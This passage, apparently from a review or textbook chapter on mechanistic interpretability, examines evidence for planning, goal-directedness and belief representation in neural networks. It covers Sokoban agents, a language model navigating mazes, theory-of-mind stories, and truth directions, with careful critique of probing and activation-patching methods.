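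A different set of levels gives stronger evidence because the edit supplied one part of a plan and the network had to work out another. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor for good. Without extra time, the agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. The researchers added a single arrow that showed the agent stepping into the corridor, but no arrow for the box. This edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the box out of the way and go in. An arrow for the box did no better than a random vector in the second layer, but worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans around the second layer.

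These were all purpose-built levels. On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque's 2024 team changed a box's direction as intended in 49 per cent of attempts and the agent's own direction in 7 per cent. They also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without jamming the box. On this second measure, they succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time for boxes and 21 per cent for the agent. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly and raised the second measure to 86 per cent for boxes and 53 per cent for the agent. When the 2024 team stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so the edits had changed the agent's route but not its goal.

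### Could these be reflexes?

A sceptic could say that the network has only learned many associations between visible patterns and moves, and that the probes detect which associations are about to apply. The comparison with probes that read the board does not rule this out, because those probes were linear and saw only part of the board, while a learned association could be nonlinear or depend on more of the board.

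The corridor levels are a better test. Bush and colleagues made versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps of thinking time, respectively. The picture does not change while the agent stands still, so an agent that simply associated pictures with moves would make the same move however long it waited. One would expect this pattern if a line of arrows has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

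The researchers also changed the walls during play. In all five of their examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the arrows moved to another route. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples. In the other two, the network kept its longer route, possibly because it does little further computation once a route is complete. Its plans therefore change sensibly with the layout, but less reliably when a shortcut opens than when a route is blocked.

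The network even draws routes from boxes to targets on boards that contain no agent. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence of a general search procedure, because no response tied to the agent's surroundings could produce these routes. But the result also suggests that the presence of boxes and targets triggers the procedure whether or not a plan would be useful.

The distinction between plan and reflex looks less sharp when we look at the weights. Copying an arrow to the next square and erasing a line that meets a wall are both fixed computations, much like the rigidity constraint in early vision. Repeated over many ticks, these local rules produce a route that depends on the board's whole layout.

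Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush's team describe it as a search in both directions at once. Taufeeque's 2024 team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they found no activation that recorded a plan's value. A year later, they described how the network suppresses weaker arrows. This may reconcile the two views, since it lets the network choose between routes square by square without giving any route an overall score.

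The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. It treats the strength of the arrows as a learned measure of value. Training penalized every step, but the arrows do not record the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

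### A stored goal and a cue that attracts

An agent can approach an object because its network is working towards some outcome, or simply because perceiving the object triggers the approach. The resulting behavior looks the same on easy layouts, but differs when the outcome requires moving away from the object or when reaching the object achieves nothing. An agent that is only responding to the object should approach it even in those cases, as the language-model agent in the next section is drawn to a useless key.

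The maze results leave this open. The agent went to the cheese less often when the path was long, as an agent comparing routes might. But straight-line distance may also have mattered, which looks more like attraction to something nearby. The experiments also did not include worthless cheese. The agent's pull towards the corner persists when there is no cheese, so it cannot be a response to seeing cheese, though it is stronger when the maze has an open path right into the corner.

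The Sokoban network's behavior depends on how long it computes. With no extra time, the agent at the corridor entrance pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target, as if the target were a cue. After a few more steps of computation on the same picture, it first pushes the box away from that target, which a simple attraction to targets would not explain.

The most direct test would change the goal while keeping the layout fixed. An edit that replaced "boxes on targets" with "boxes off targets" should redirect the agent sensibly on every board, not just make certain moves more likely. None of these experiments made such an edit, and there may be no activation to edit, because the goal seems to be built into the weights that start lines of arrows at boxes and targets. If so, the Sokoban network adapts its plans coherently to the facts on the board but always pursues the same goal.

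## A language model told to reach a square on a grid

A language model can receive its goal in words, unlike the maze and Sokoban networks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a marked square in a maze. They then compared its moves with a map of the maze that they had decoded from its activations. The model has about 20 billion parameters and writes out some reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has published its weights, so researchers can read and edit its activations.

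Each prompt contains the rules and a maze drawn as rows of symbols, with one token per square: a hash for a wall, an underscore for open floor, A for the agent and G for the goal. The model is told to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. It names one move (up, down, left or right) and then receives the updated maze. It sees the whole maze. In early trials with part of the maze hidden, it retraced its steps and headed into dead ends it had already seen. The more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking did the same, so it would have been hard to tell whether a model that failed this way lacked the ability or the goal.

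The mazes were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six densities of wall, from an empty room to a maze without loops. The model tried ten mazes of each size and density, ten times each. A move was optimal if it began a shortest path to the goal. All the model's moves were optimal in empty rooms, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. The share of optimal moves also fell with size, from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest.

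Arghal's team also reflected the mazes, rotated them by a quarter turn, exchanged their rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. Each change keeps the shortest path the same length, and none made a significant difference across 300 pairs of mazes. This is limited evidence against a habit such as going right. If the original goals already lay in all directions, an agent that tends to go right would do better in some mirrored mazes and worse in others, so its average would stay the same. The model's success with goals in many places is better evidence against such a habit.

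All these variations change the facts but not the goal. The experimenters never told the model to avoid G or to take the longest route. This is like moving the key in the drawer example without changing what Anna wants.

### A key that opens nothing

In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Other mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs.

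Collecting a key that lies on a shortest path does not lengthen the route, so the 67.3 per cent is compatible with the stated goal. The paper also does not report how often the model took that route when there was no key on it, so the figure cannot be compared with a baseline. Leaving the shortest path for a useless key departs more clearly from the goal, and is what one would expect if a familiar cue attracts the agent.

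Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys in games lead to progress, and that the stated goal does not always override this association. The prompt may also explain the behavior. For mazes with keys, it described how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. The model may have been following that instruction even in mazes without doors, where the key had no use. Running those mazes with a prompt that describes the key as useless would help distinguish the two explanations.

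### A map decoded from three tokens

The team trained probes on the residual stream at the last three tokens before the reasoning starts, to find out what the model represented. These tokens only mark the format of the conversation and are the same in every prompt, so any information they contain about the maze must have come through attention. A probe takes their activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square is wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. Repeating this for every square gives a decoded map.

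An MLP probe on layer 15 identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, with a peak of 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 mazes. The paper gives 39.1 per cent for a linear probe in the same setting, but a chart in the conference presentation by Arghal and colleagues shows 39.1 per cent for 15-by-15 mazes and 31.6 per cent for 11-by-11 mazes. They conclude that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the linear probe could not have succeeded however the model encodes the walls. The probe adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates. Within one maze the activations are the same for every square, so the probe can assign each kind of square to only one convex region. It therefore can't label all four edges of a maze as wall without also labeling everything inside them as wall.

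A linear probe with a separate output for each square avoids this problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on the same model in *Represented but Not Used*, and it correctly labelled 96.3 per cent of squares as free, blocked or not yet seen. Guessing each square's most common label gave about 61 per cent. The result shows that this model can store a map that a linear probe can read. It may not carry over to larger mazes drawn in symbols, because the grids were only five squares wide and the prompt listed the known squares by their coordinates.

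The MLP probe's maps are imprecise. On 15-by-15 mazes, it labelled 87 per cent of true goal squares as the goal, but only 7 per cent of the squares it gave that label were correct. It therefore labelled about twelve squares per maze as the goal. These tended to cluster around the true goal, and the square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps away, compared with more than eight steps between two squares picked at random from the maze's interior.

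### Judging moves against the decoded map

Suppose the model moves left when the shortest path runs to the right. It may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal with a false belief about the grid, under which moving left makes sense. Arghal and colleagues also allow for an agent that has the right goal and correct beliefs about the grid but cannot work out the moves.

At every step, the team decoded a map, placed the agent and the goal on their most likely squares, and worked out which moves would be optimal on that map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal in the true maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. An agent without the goal would have no reason to favour these mistakes, so a high share of them suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal with a mistaken belief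 about the maze.

The rate should be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which the paper doesn't give. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal, so even a map unrelated to the model might agree with a quarter to a half of its mistakes. The rate was well above that range, at 88.4 per cent, in the sparsest mazes with any walls. It was 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. Only one move is ever optimal in a maze without loops, so chance there would be about a quarter.

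The true maze also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, since about 87 per cent of moves were optimal in it. For the largest mazes, the published rates imply roughly this division of moves, in per cent:

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the true maze | 66 | 13 |
| Wrong in the true maze | 13 | 8 |

(The paper also lists an "agreement" rate, which it describes as the share of moves right on both. In the smallest mazes this is higher than the share right on the decoded map, so it must measure something else.)

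Many of the decoded map's errors probably come from the probe. If the map matched what the model believed, the upper right cell should be nearly empty, because a model that acted on a false map would be right only by accident. But that cell contains as many cases as the one diagonally opposite. A useful control would be to move the agent and goal at random on the true map, by about as much as the probe misplaces them, and count how many of the model's mistakes become optimal.

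To handle the blurring, Arghal and colleagues consider the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then account for more of the model's moves than the true maze does. But a larger set of positions makes more moves count as optimal, so some improvement would occur even if the extra positions were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

Mistaken maps cannot explain every failure. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how far each possible move would leave the agent from the goal, given the squares seen so far. In 37.5 per cent of the situations they tested, the probe ranked a best move first while GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse one. The opposite happened in 0.1 per cent. When the model chose a worse move on these small grids, its activations usually contained enough information to choose well.

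### What changes after reasoning

The same kind of probe works less well on the tokens that follow the model's reasoning. Overall accuracy drops from 75 to 60 per cent, and the share of goal squares it finds drops from 83 to 56 per cent. The maze is still in the prompt, and the model can retrieve it through attention at later tokens, so the drop doesn't show that the model has lost the map.

The model's next move is easier to decode after it reasons. Arghal's team trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at the same three tokens. The transformer predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its guess about one move to guess the next. With two layers, it predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations before reasoning worked better, though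 the decoder got all of the first five right in only 7.3 per cent of cases. The team concludes that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the broad layout towards representing the immediate choice.

Random guessing would get five moves in a row right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a decoder could beat that by knowing only roughly where the goal lay, because agents often take several steps in one direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that information about the future may be decodable because it helps with the current prediction, even if it isn't part of a plan. The maze results are therefore weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments, in which editing one part of a plan changed the rest.

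### Could the probe be doing the work?

A language model's final activations almost surely determine its whole prompt, so a powerful enough probe could in principle extract the maze from them and solve it itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a random-label test, called a *control task*, to show how large this risk can be. The real task was to label words by part of speech, and in the control each word kept one random label wherever it occurred.

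A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its success on the real labels was poor evidence about the activations. An MLP with 10 hidden units still scored 97.2 on the real labels, but only 80.6 on the random ones.

The maze probe had 1,024 hidden units. It could have learned what mazes are generally like, though memorising the training mazes would not have helped it much because the test mazes were new. The example mazes in the prompts have walls all the way round the edge. If the test mazes do too, 24 of the 49 squares in a 7-by-7 maze are always wall, and a probe could label them correctly from their coordinates alone.

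Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit the maze. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches succeed more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. A probe trained on these labels can learn only how often patches from that position work. All 50 main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts. In the maze, one could shuffle the labels of each square among mazes of the same size. The difference in performance between the real and shuffled probes would show how much information the activations add to the coordinates.

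Even a well-chosen control task can give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model, which scored 74.5 per cent on random labels. This made it the least trustworthy probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test had suggested the opposite. The measure depends on the assumption that only the probe can have learned the random labels, and the paper questions whether making the labels random guarantees this.

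Arghal and colleagues varied the size of their plan decoder to check whether it was solving the maze itself. If it were, they argue, a larger decoder should do better. After the model had reasoned, a two-layer decoder did better than a four-layer one, and even a one-layer decoder predicted the next move about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the next move is easy to read. It is less convincing for longer plans, because the one-layer decoder's accuracy fell quickly with length, as one would expect if the larger decoders were working out part of the plan themselves. The four-layer decoder may also have done worse simply because it had only 3,000 training examples.

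### Readable but hard to change

None of these checks shows that the model uses the map, so the team also tried patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed only in where the agent or the goal was. The model chose an optimal move in each maze, and no move was optimal in both mazes of a pair. The team copied activations from one maze into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, either at the maze tokens or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning. None of the 456 patches changed the model's move.

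Patching every layer at once did change the model's move, but only when the patch was applied at the maze tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both mazes had the same best move, the model chose that move in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

The successful patches reveal little about the map. Replacing the activations of the maze's tokens in every layer is much like typing in a different maze, and replacing everything just before the answer copies over the answer. Some of the failures are also unsurprising. A patch just before the reasoning leaves the original maze in the prompt, where the model can reread it. A patch at layer 23 is too late for other tokens to pick up a change in the maze, because the model has only 24 layers. The failure at the maze's own tokens in layer 7 is harder to dismiss, because most of the layers come afterwards.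 Arghal and colleagues infer that the information is spread across layers. They patched single layers and all layers at once, but no groups in between, so they could not tell how widely it is spread.

If researchers can read a map from a model's activations but editing it doesn't change the output, the model may still be using copies of the map elsewhere. The map may also be what *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal influence on the output. Or the researchers may have made the wrong edit. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching at the right layer did.

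Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a probe can combine information the model uses with information the model ignores. They broke a model's activations into separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

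An intervention can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no conclusion about whether the model used the information, because a planned check on its steering method failed. The maze study has no comparable check on its single-layer patches, such as an edit at one layer that is known to change the model's move.

Luo and colleagues got better results by learning their edits from natural changes in the activations. They recorded how the activations shifted when a prompt marked a square as blocked instead of free, and related these shifts to changes in the predicted distances to the goal. Adding the resulting vectors in later layers made the models favour the better move more consistently than steering along the probe's direction did. Random vectors of the same size had no such consistent effect. When the team applied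 the edits throughout a run, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64 of 100 mazes, up from 58. Part of that gain may have come from another step in the procedure, which replaced any move into a known obstacle with the probe's preferred move.

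## Stories in which two characters believe different things

Copying activations at a single layer never changed the maze model's move, but it works much better on short stories about what each character knows. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace how a language model answers questions about such stories.

The stories are based on a test that psychologists designed for young children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" is relying on what Sally believes, since the marble is no longer there.

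In a typical story from Prakash's team, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to identify what one of them believes a container holds. Under its instructions, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief. Some stories don't specify who can see whom, in which case the model should assume that neither character saw the other's actions. Others specify, for example, that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, so Bob knows what is in the cup but Carla doesn't know what is in the bottle.

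### Pointers and addresses

The model processes the story before the question, so its input does not yet specify which fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues propose that it labels the facts and looks up the right one later. The labels are *ordering IDs*, which mark each character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.

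Prakash and colleagues call this lookup a *lookback*. The network copies the same label to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier word with the information to be retrieved, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, sits at a later word. Attention computes a query vector at the later word and a key vector at each earlier one, and gives more weight to the words whose keys have a large dot product with the query. A pointer and its matching address produce a large dot product, so attention copies the payload to the later word.

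Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. While processing the story, the network stores the labels "second character", "second container" and "second drink" at the word "coffee". It stores the corresponding "first" labels at "beer".
2. The labels for Carla and the cup reach the final token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Together they point to "coffee", because that is where both labels match. This *binding lookback* retrieves the label "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
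3. The label "second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the copy stored at "coffee", and this *answer lookback* retrieves the word.

If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, the labels are "first character" and "second container". No drink has both labels, so the answer should be "unknown".

### Swapping the drink or the pointer to it

If the model uses this algorithm, the final token should, at some layers, contain information about *which* drink to retrieve without containing the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using 80 pairs of stories in each experiment.

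In the example's original story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the final token from the source run into the original run, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the patched run consistently answered "beer". When they copied it at layers after 56, the patched run answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

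The answer "tea" is weak evidence for the algorithm, because a late enough swap copies over the finished answer no matter how the network computed it. The answer "beer" is stronger evidence, because it is not the answer to either story and the source story doesn't mention it. As in the drawer example, the network seems to have combined information from both runs, with the swap carrying something like "the first drink" and the network then looking that up in the original story.

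Another possibility is that the swap just disrupted the answer "coffee", leaving "beer" as the only other drink in the story. This is less likely because a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, still behaved as the algorithm predicts on stories with three drinks, where disrupting one answer leaves two others to choose from.

To test the binding lookback, the researchers used a source story with the same facts as the original but with its two sentences in the opposite order, so the model answers "coffee" for both stories. They replaced the activation at "beer" in the original with the activation at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". This kept each word the same but switched its labels from first to second, or from second to first. At layers 33 to 38, the replacement made the model answer "beer", although nothing in either story suggests that Carla's cup contains beer.

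The algorithm also predicts that some swaps should have no effect. The labels start at the names and containers, and the network copies them into both the address and the pointer. Swapping the labels at the names and containers should therefore change both copies, which would still match, and leave the answer the same. In the experiment, the answer rarely changed. But when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, swaps at layers 20 to 34 made the model name the other drink.

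### Scoring the match

This way of testing an algorithm belongs to the theory of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is treated as a set of variables, each computed from others, and researchers match each variable to some part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the central requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

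Here L is the network, i is an edit to it, H is the algorithm, and ω(i) is the matching edit to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Editing the network and then translating the result should give the same values as making the matching edit to the algorithm.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the patched network gives the same final answer as the patched algorithm would. The score therefore depends on the researcher's hypothesis as well as the patch. If the hypothesis is that the final token contains a pointer at layer 40, the predicted answer is "beer", and a swap at that layer scores highly. If the hypothesis is that the token contains the drink at that layer, the predicted answer is "tea", and the same swap scores poorly.

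### Who saw what

The model needs another step when a story says who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions". A *visibility lookback* later uses this ID to retrieve information about Carla, so that the model can answer questions about what Bob saw her do.

To test this, the team used source stories in which the character could see the other's actions and original stories in which the character could not. A successful patch would change the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching only the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, patching worked only when applied to both places.

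Prakash and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because patching only one place changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the answer lookback. If the information moved gradually from one place to the other by a different route, patching either place alone might also fail partway through, and patching both would still work. The team also doesn't know exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

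### How far the results reach

The team used only stories that the model answered correctly. This excluded few cases for Llama-3-70B, which was right on 95 per cent of stories without visibility sentences and 92 per cent of stories with them. But the results give little evidence about why it fails on the rest. Studying the wrong answers could show whether they begin with a pointer to the wrong drink, or with the right pointer and a failed lookup.

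The main swaps gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Smaller models often could not do the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered only 31 per cent of the questions correctly when the story included visibility sentences. None of the three main models consistently solved three-character stories with visibility sentences, so the team left those sentences out when testing stories with three characters. Models may also process longer stories differently, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position has much less influence in the middle of long lists.

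Prakash's team found similar patterns in BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. Swapping the pointer worked at layers 33 to 51, and swapping the answer worked after layer 59. However, the directions in activation space that carried this information differed substantially from those in the restaurant stories. The network may follow the same kind of procedure in both sets of stories, but it doesn't seem to encode a character's beliefs the same way.

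A more basic limitation is that nobody in the restaurant stories has a false belief. Bob and Carla never move or replace a drink, so each of them is either right about a container or has no belief about it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of beliefs about other people's beliefs, classes a question as solvable by shortcut if, for example, its answer matches the actual state of affairs. Every restaurant question whose answer is a drink fits this description. The model has to consider the character only to decide whether to answer "unknown".

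### Can the edits create the mechanism they seem to find?

Prakash and colleagues also repeated some swaps on only part of the activation. They trained a filter to select the directions whose replacement made the predicted answer most likely. The resulting edit could produce that answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of how this can happen. A network copies its input x through three units, whose activations are x, 0 and x. Its output is

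0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

We can run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit and by 0 on the second, so the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as the x = 5 run, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

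Makelov's team found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone. The correct name here is "Mary". Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching the layer's whole activation slightly increased this preference.

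In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the small example, patching the third unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But if a researcher removes the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test would label the one working unit an illusion. They also regard the GPT-2 edit as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that even a partial effect matters, because several components often contribute to the same answer.

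The problem hardly affects the main restaurant results, whoever is right about GPT-2. Prakash's team got the same pattern when they swapped the whole residual stream vector at the final token, so the pattern doesn't depend on choosing a particular direction within that vector. Makelov and colleagues also consider residual stream patches less prone to the illusion, because everything the network has computed at that position so far must pass through the residual stream.

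*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. Researchers often transform a network's activations before looking for an algorithm's variables in them, usually with a linear map such as a rotation. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies the whole input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer from an activation and select an activation that produces this answer.

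The team also showed in practice that non-linear maps can get a perfect score on a network that has learned nothing. They trained the maps on language models with random weights, which could not do the task of choosing between two names, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

These maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new cases offers some protection. Linear maps also followed the models' real performance more closely, though Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify preferring them. Geiger and colleagues likewise think researchers should judge such mappings by how well they generalise and predict. This objection applies to methods that search for a suitable subspace, although keeping the search linear limits how much the map can do by itself. It does not apply to the whole-vector swaps in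 the restaurant stories, which involve no trained map.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Even if the lookbacks are real, they may be a general way of tracking which pieces of information belong together. The network could use the same procedure for the contents of a list or a table, where no beliefs are involved.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this with three kinds of prompt. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is Python code in which later changes to the list `a` also appear in `b` if the program created `b` with `b = a`, but not if it used `b = a.copy()`. In each case, a belief, photograph or list either preserves the old state or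 matches the new one.

The team copied the output of one attention head at a time between prompts and measured how much this shifted the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A later group retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across all 1,920 heads was very similar for beliefs and code (correlation 0.90) and fairly similar for beliefs and photographs (0.76).

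Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers steered 22 of the heads that mattered for out-of-date beliefs by adding the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. The difference calculated from photograph prompts shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 points on the model's scoring scale, slightly more than the difference from belief prompts (20.9). The difference from code prompts shifted them by 15.6 points. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On code prompts, for example, the difference from beliefs had only 36 per cent of the effect of the difference from code.

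The network therefore seems to detect an outdated record in much the same way whether the record is a person's belief or a photograph. Sahin and colleagues found no mechanism specific to beliefs, but they did not rule one out. In people, one brain region responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, though researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

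*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering how models work, reports attention heads that help a model distinguish world knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others. Experiments that disabled these "belief heads" confirmed their roles, but did not establish that the heads are specific to beliefs. A head that is necessary for answering questions about beliefs could also help the model distinguish what a photograph shows from what is true.

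General-purpose mechanisms can still be coherently sensitive to stated beliefs, because Pylyshyn's criterion does not require a part of the mind that handles only beliefs.

### What Anna thinks and what is true

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The team looked for the part of the network that keeps these answers separate.

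One subspace controls which colour the model names. Changing it affected statements about reality almost as much as statements about Anna's belief, with 87 to 95 per cent of the effect carrying over in the three main models. The subspace therefore stores a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth. Yet a probe on the activation at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Someone who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model made the distinction there.

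The choice between belief and reality depends on a different subspace at the end of the query, which Steele and colleagues call a *router*. They took the part of an activation in this subspace from a prompt about another object in another colour and inserted it into the query about the cup. A patch from a belief prompt always made the model name the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and a patch from a reality prompt made it name the cup's true colour. If the patch had carried a colour, the model would have named the other object's colour. As with "beer" in the restaurant story, the model combined an instruction from one run with the facts in the other.

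The team trained these subspaces to produce particular answers, so the objections about artificial edits apply more here than to the whole-vector swaps. They therefore also removed each router from ordinary runs, without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore needs this information in ordinary runs too.

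Steele's team also changed the reasons a character has for a belief. When Anna and Ben each paint a cup and Carol sees only one of them do it, the model has to infer what Carol thinks. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 per cent of cases. If the prompt stated a character's belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see didn't change the answer. In a separate test on GPT-4o-mini, the prompt first stated a belief and then described someone repainting the object. The model switched to the new colour in 91 per cent of cases when the character saw the repainting, and kept the old colour in 84 per cent when the character didn't. The answers therefore usually depend on whether the character has reason to change their mind.

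A router trained on "believes" worked about as well on "reckons" and "is convinced", as one would expect if it responds to the meaning rather than to one verb.

These experiments vary what characters believe but not what they want. Sahin's food-truck question, about where Alice would go to find the truck, comes closest to involving a goal, but Alice wants to find it in every version. A story could also vary whether she wants to find or avoid the truck. An outdated belief would then have different consequences from an outdated photograph, because only the belief, together with what she wants, determines where she goes.

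## Stated premises and truth directions

Steele's team studied how models distinguish a character's belief from the facts stated in the text. Other researchers have looked for signs of whether the model itself, rather than a character, treats a statement as true. They have found *truth directions*, directions in activation space along which true and false statements tend to separate. A statement's position along such a direction gives it a score, which some researchers treat as the model's degree of belief. If the score reflects anything like a belief, it should change in response to relevant evidence. For example, telling a model that a picture shows four children playing in water should raise the score of "The children are wet", but giving it a string of random letters should not change the score.

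### Two ways to find a truth direction

The simpler method needs labelled examples. A researcher runs statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" through a model and saves the activation at the end of each. The truth direction is the average for the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

A new statement gets the score σ(θ · x), where x is its activation minus the overall average activation. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

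In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) preferred the difference of means to logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. When activations also vary with a statement's topic, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the direction it finds away from the topic direction. This separates true from false statements well, but the result is not the direction along which the model represents truth. The difference of means avoids this problem if the true and false statements cover the same topics.

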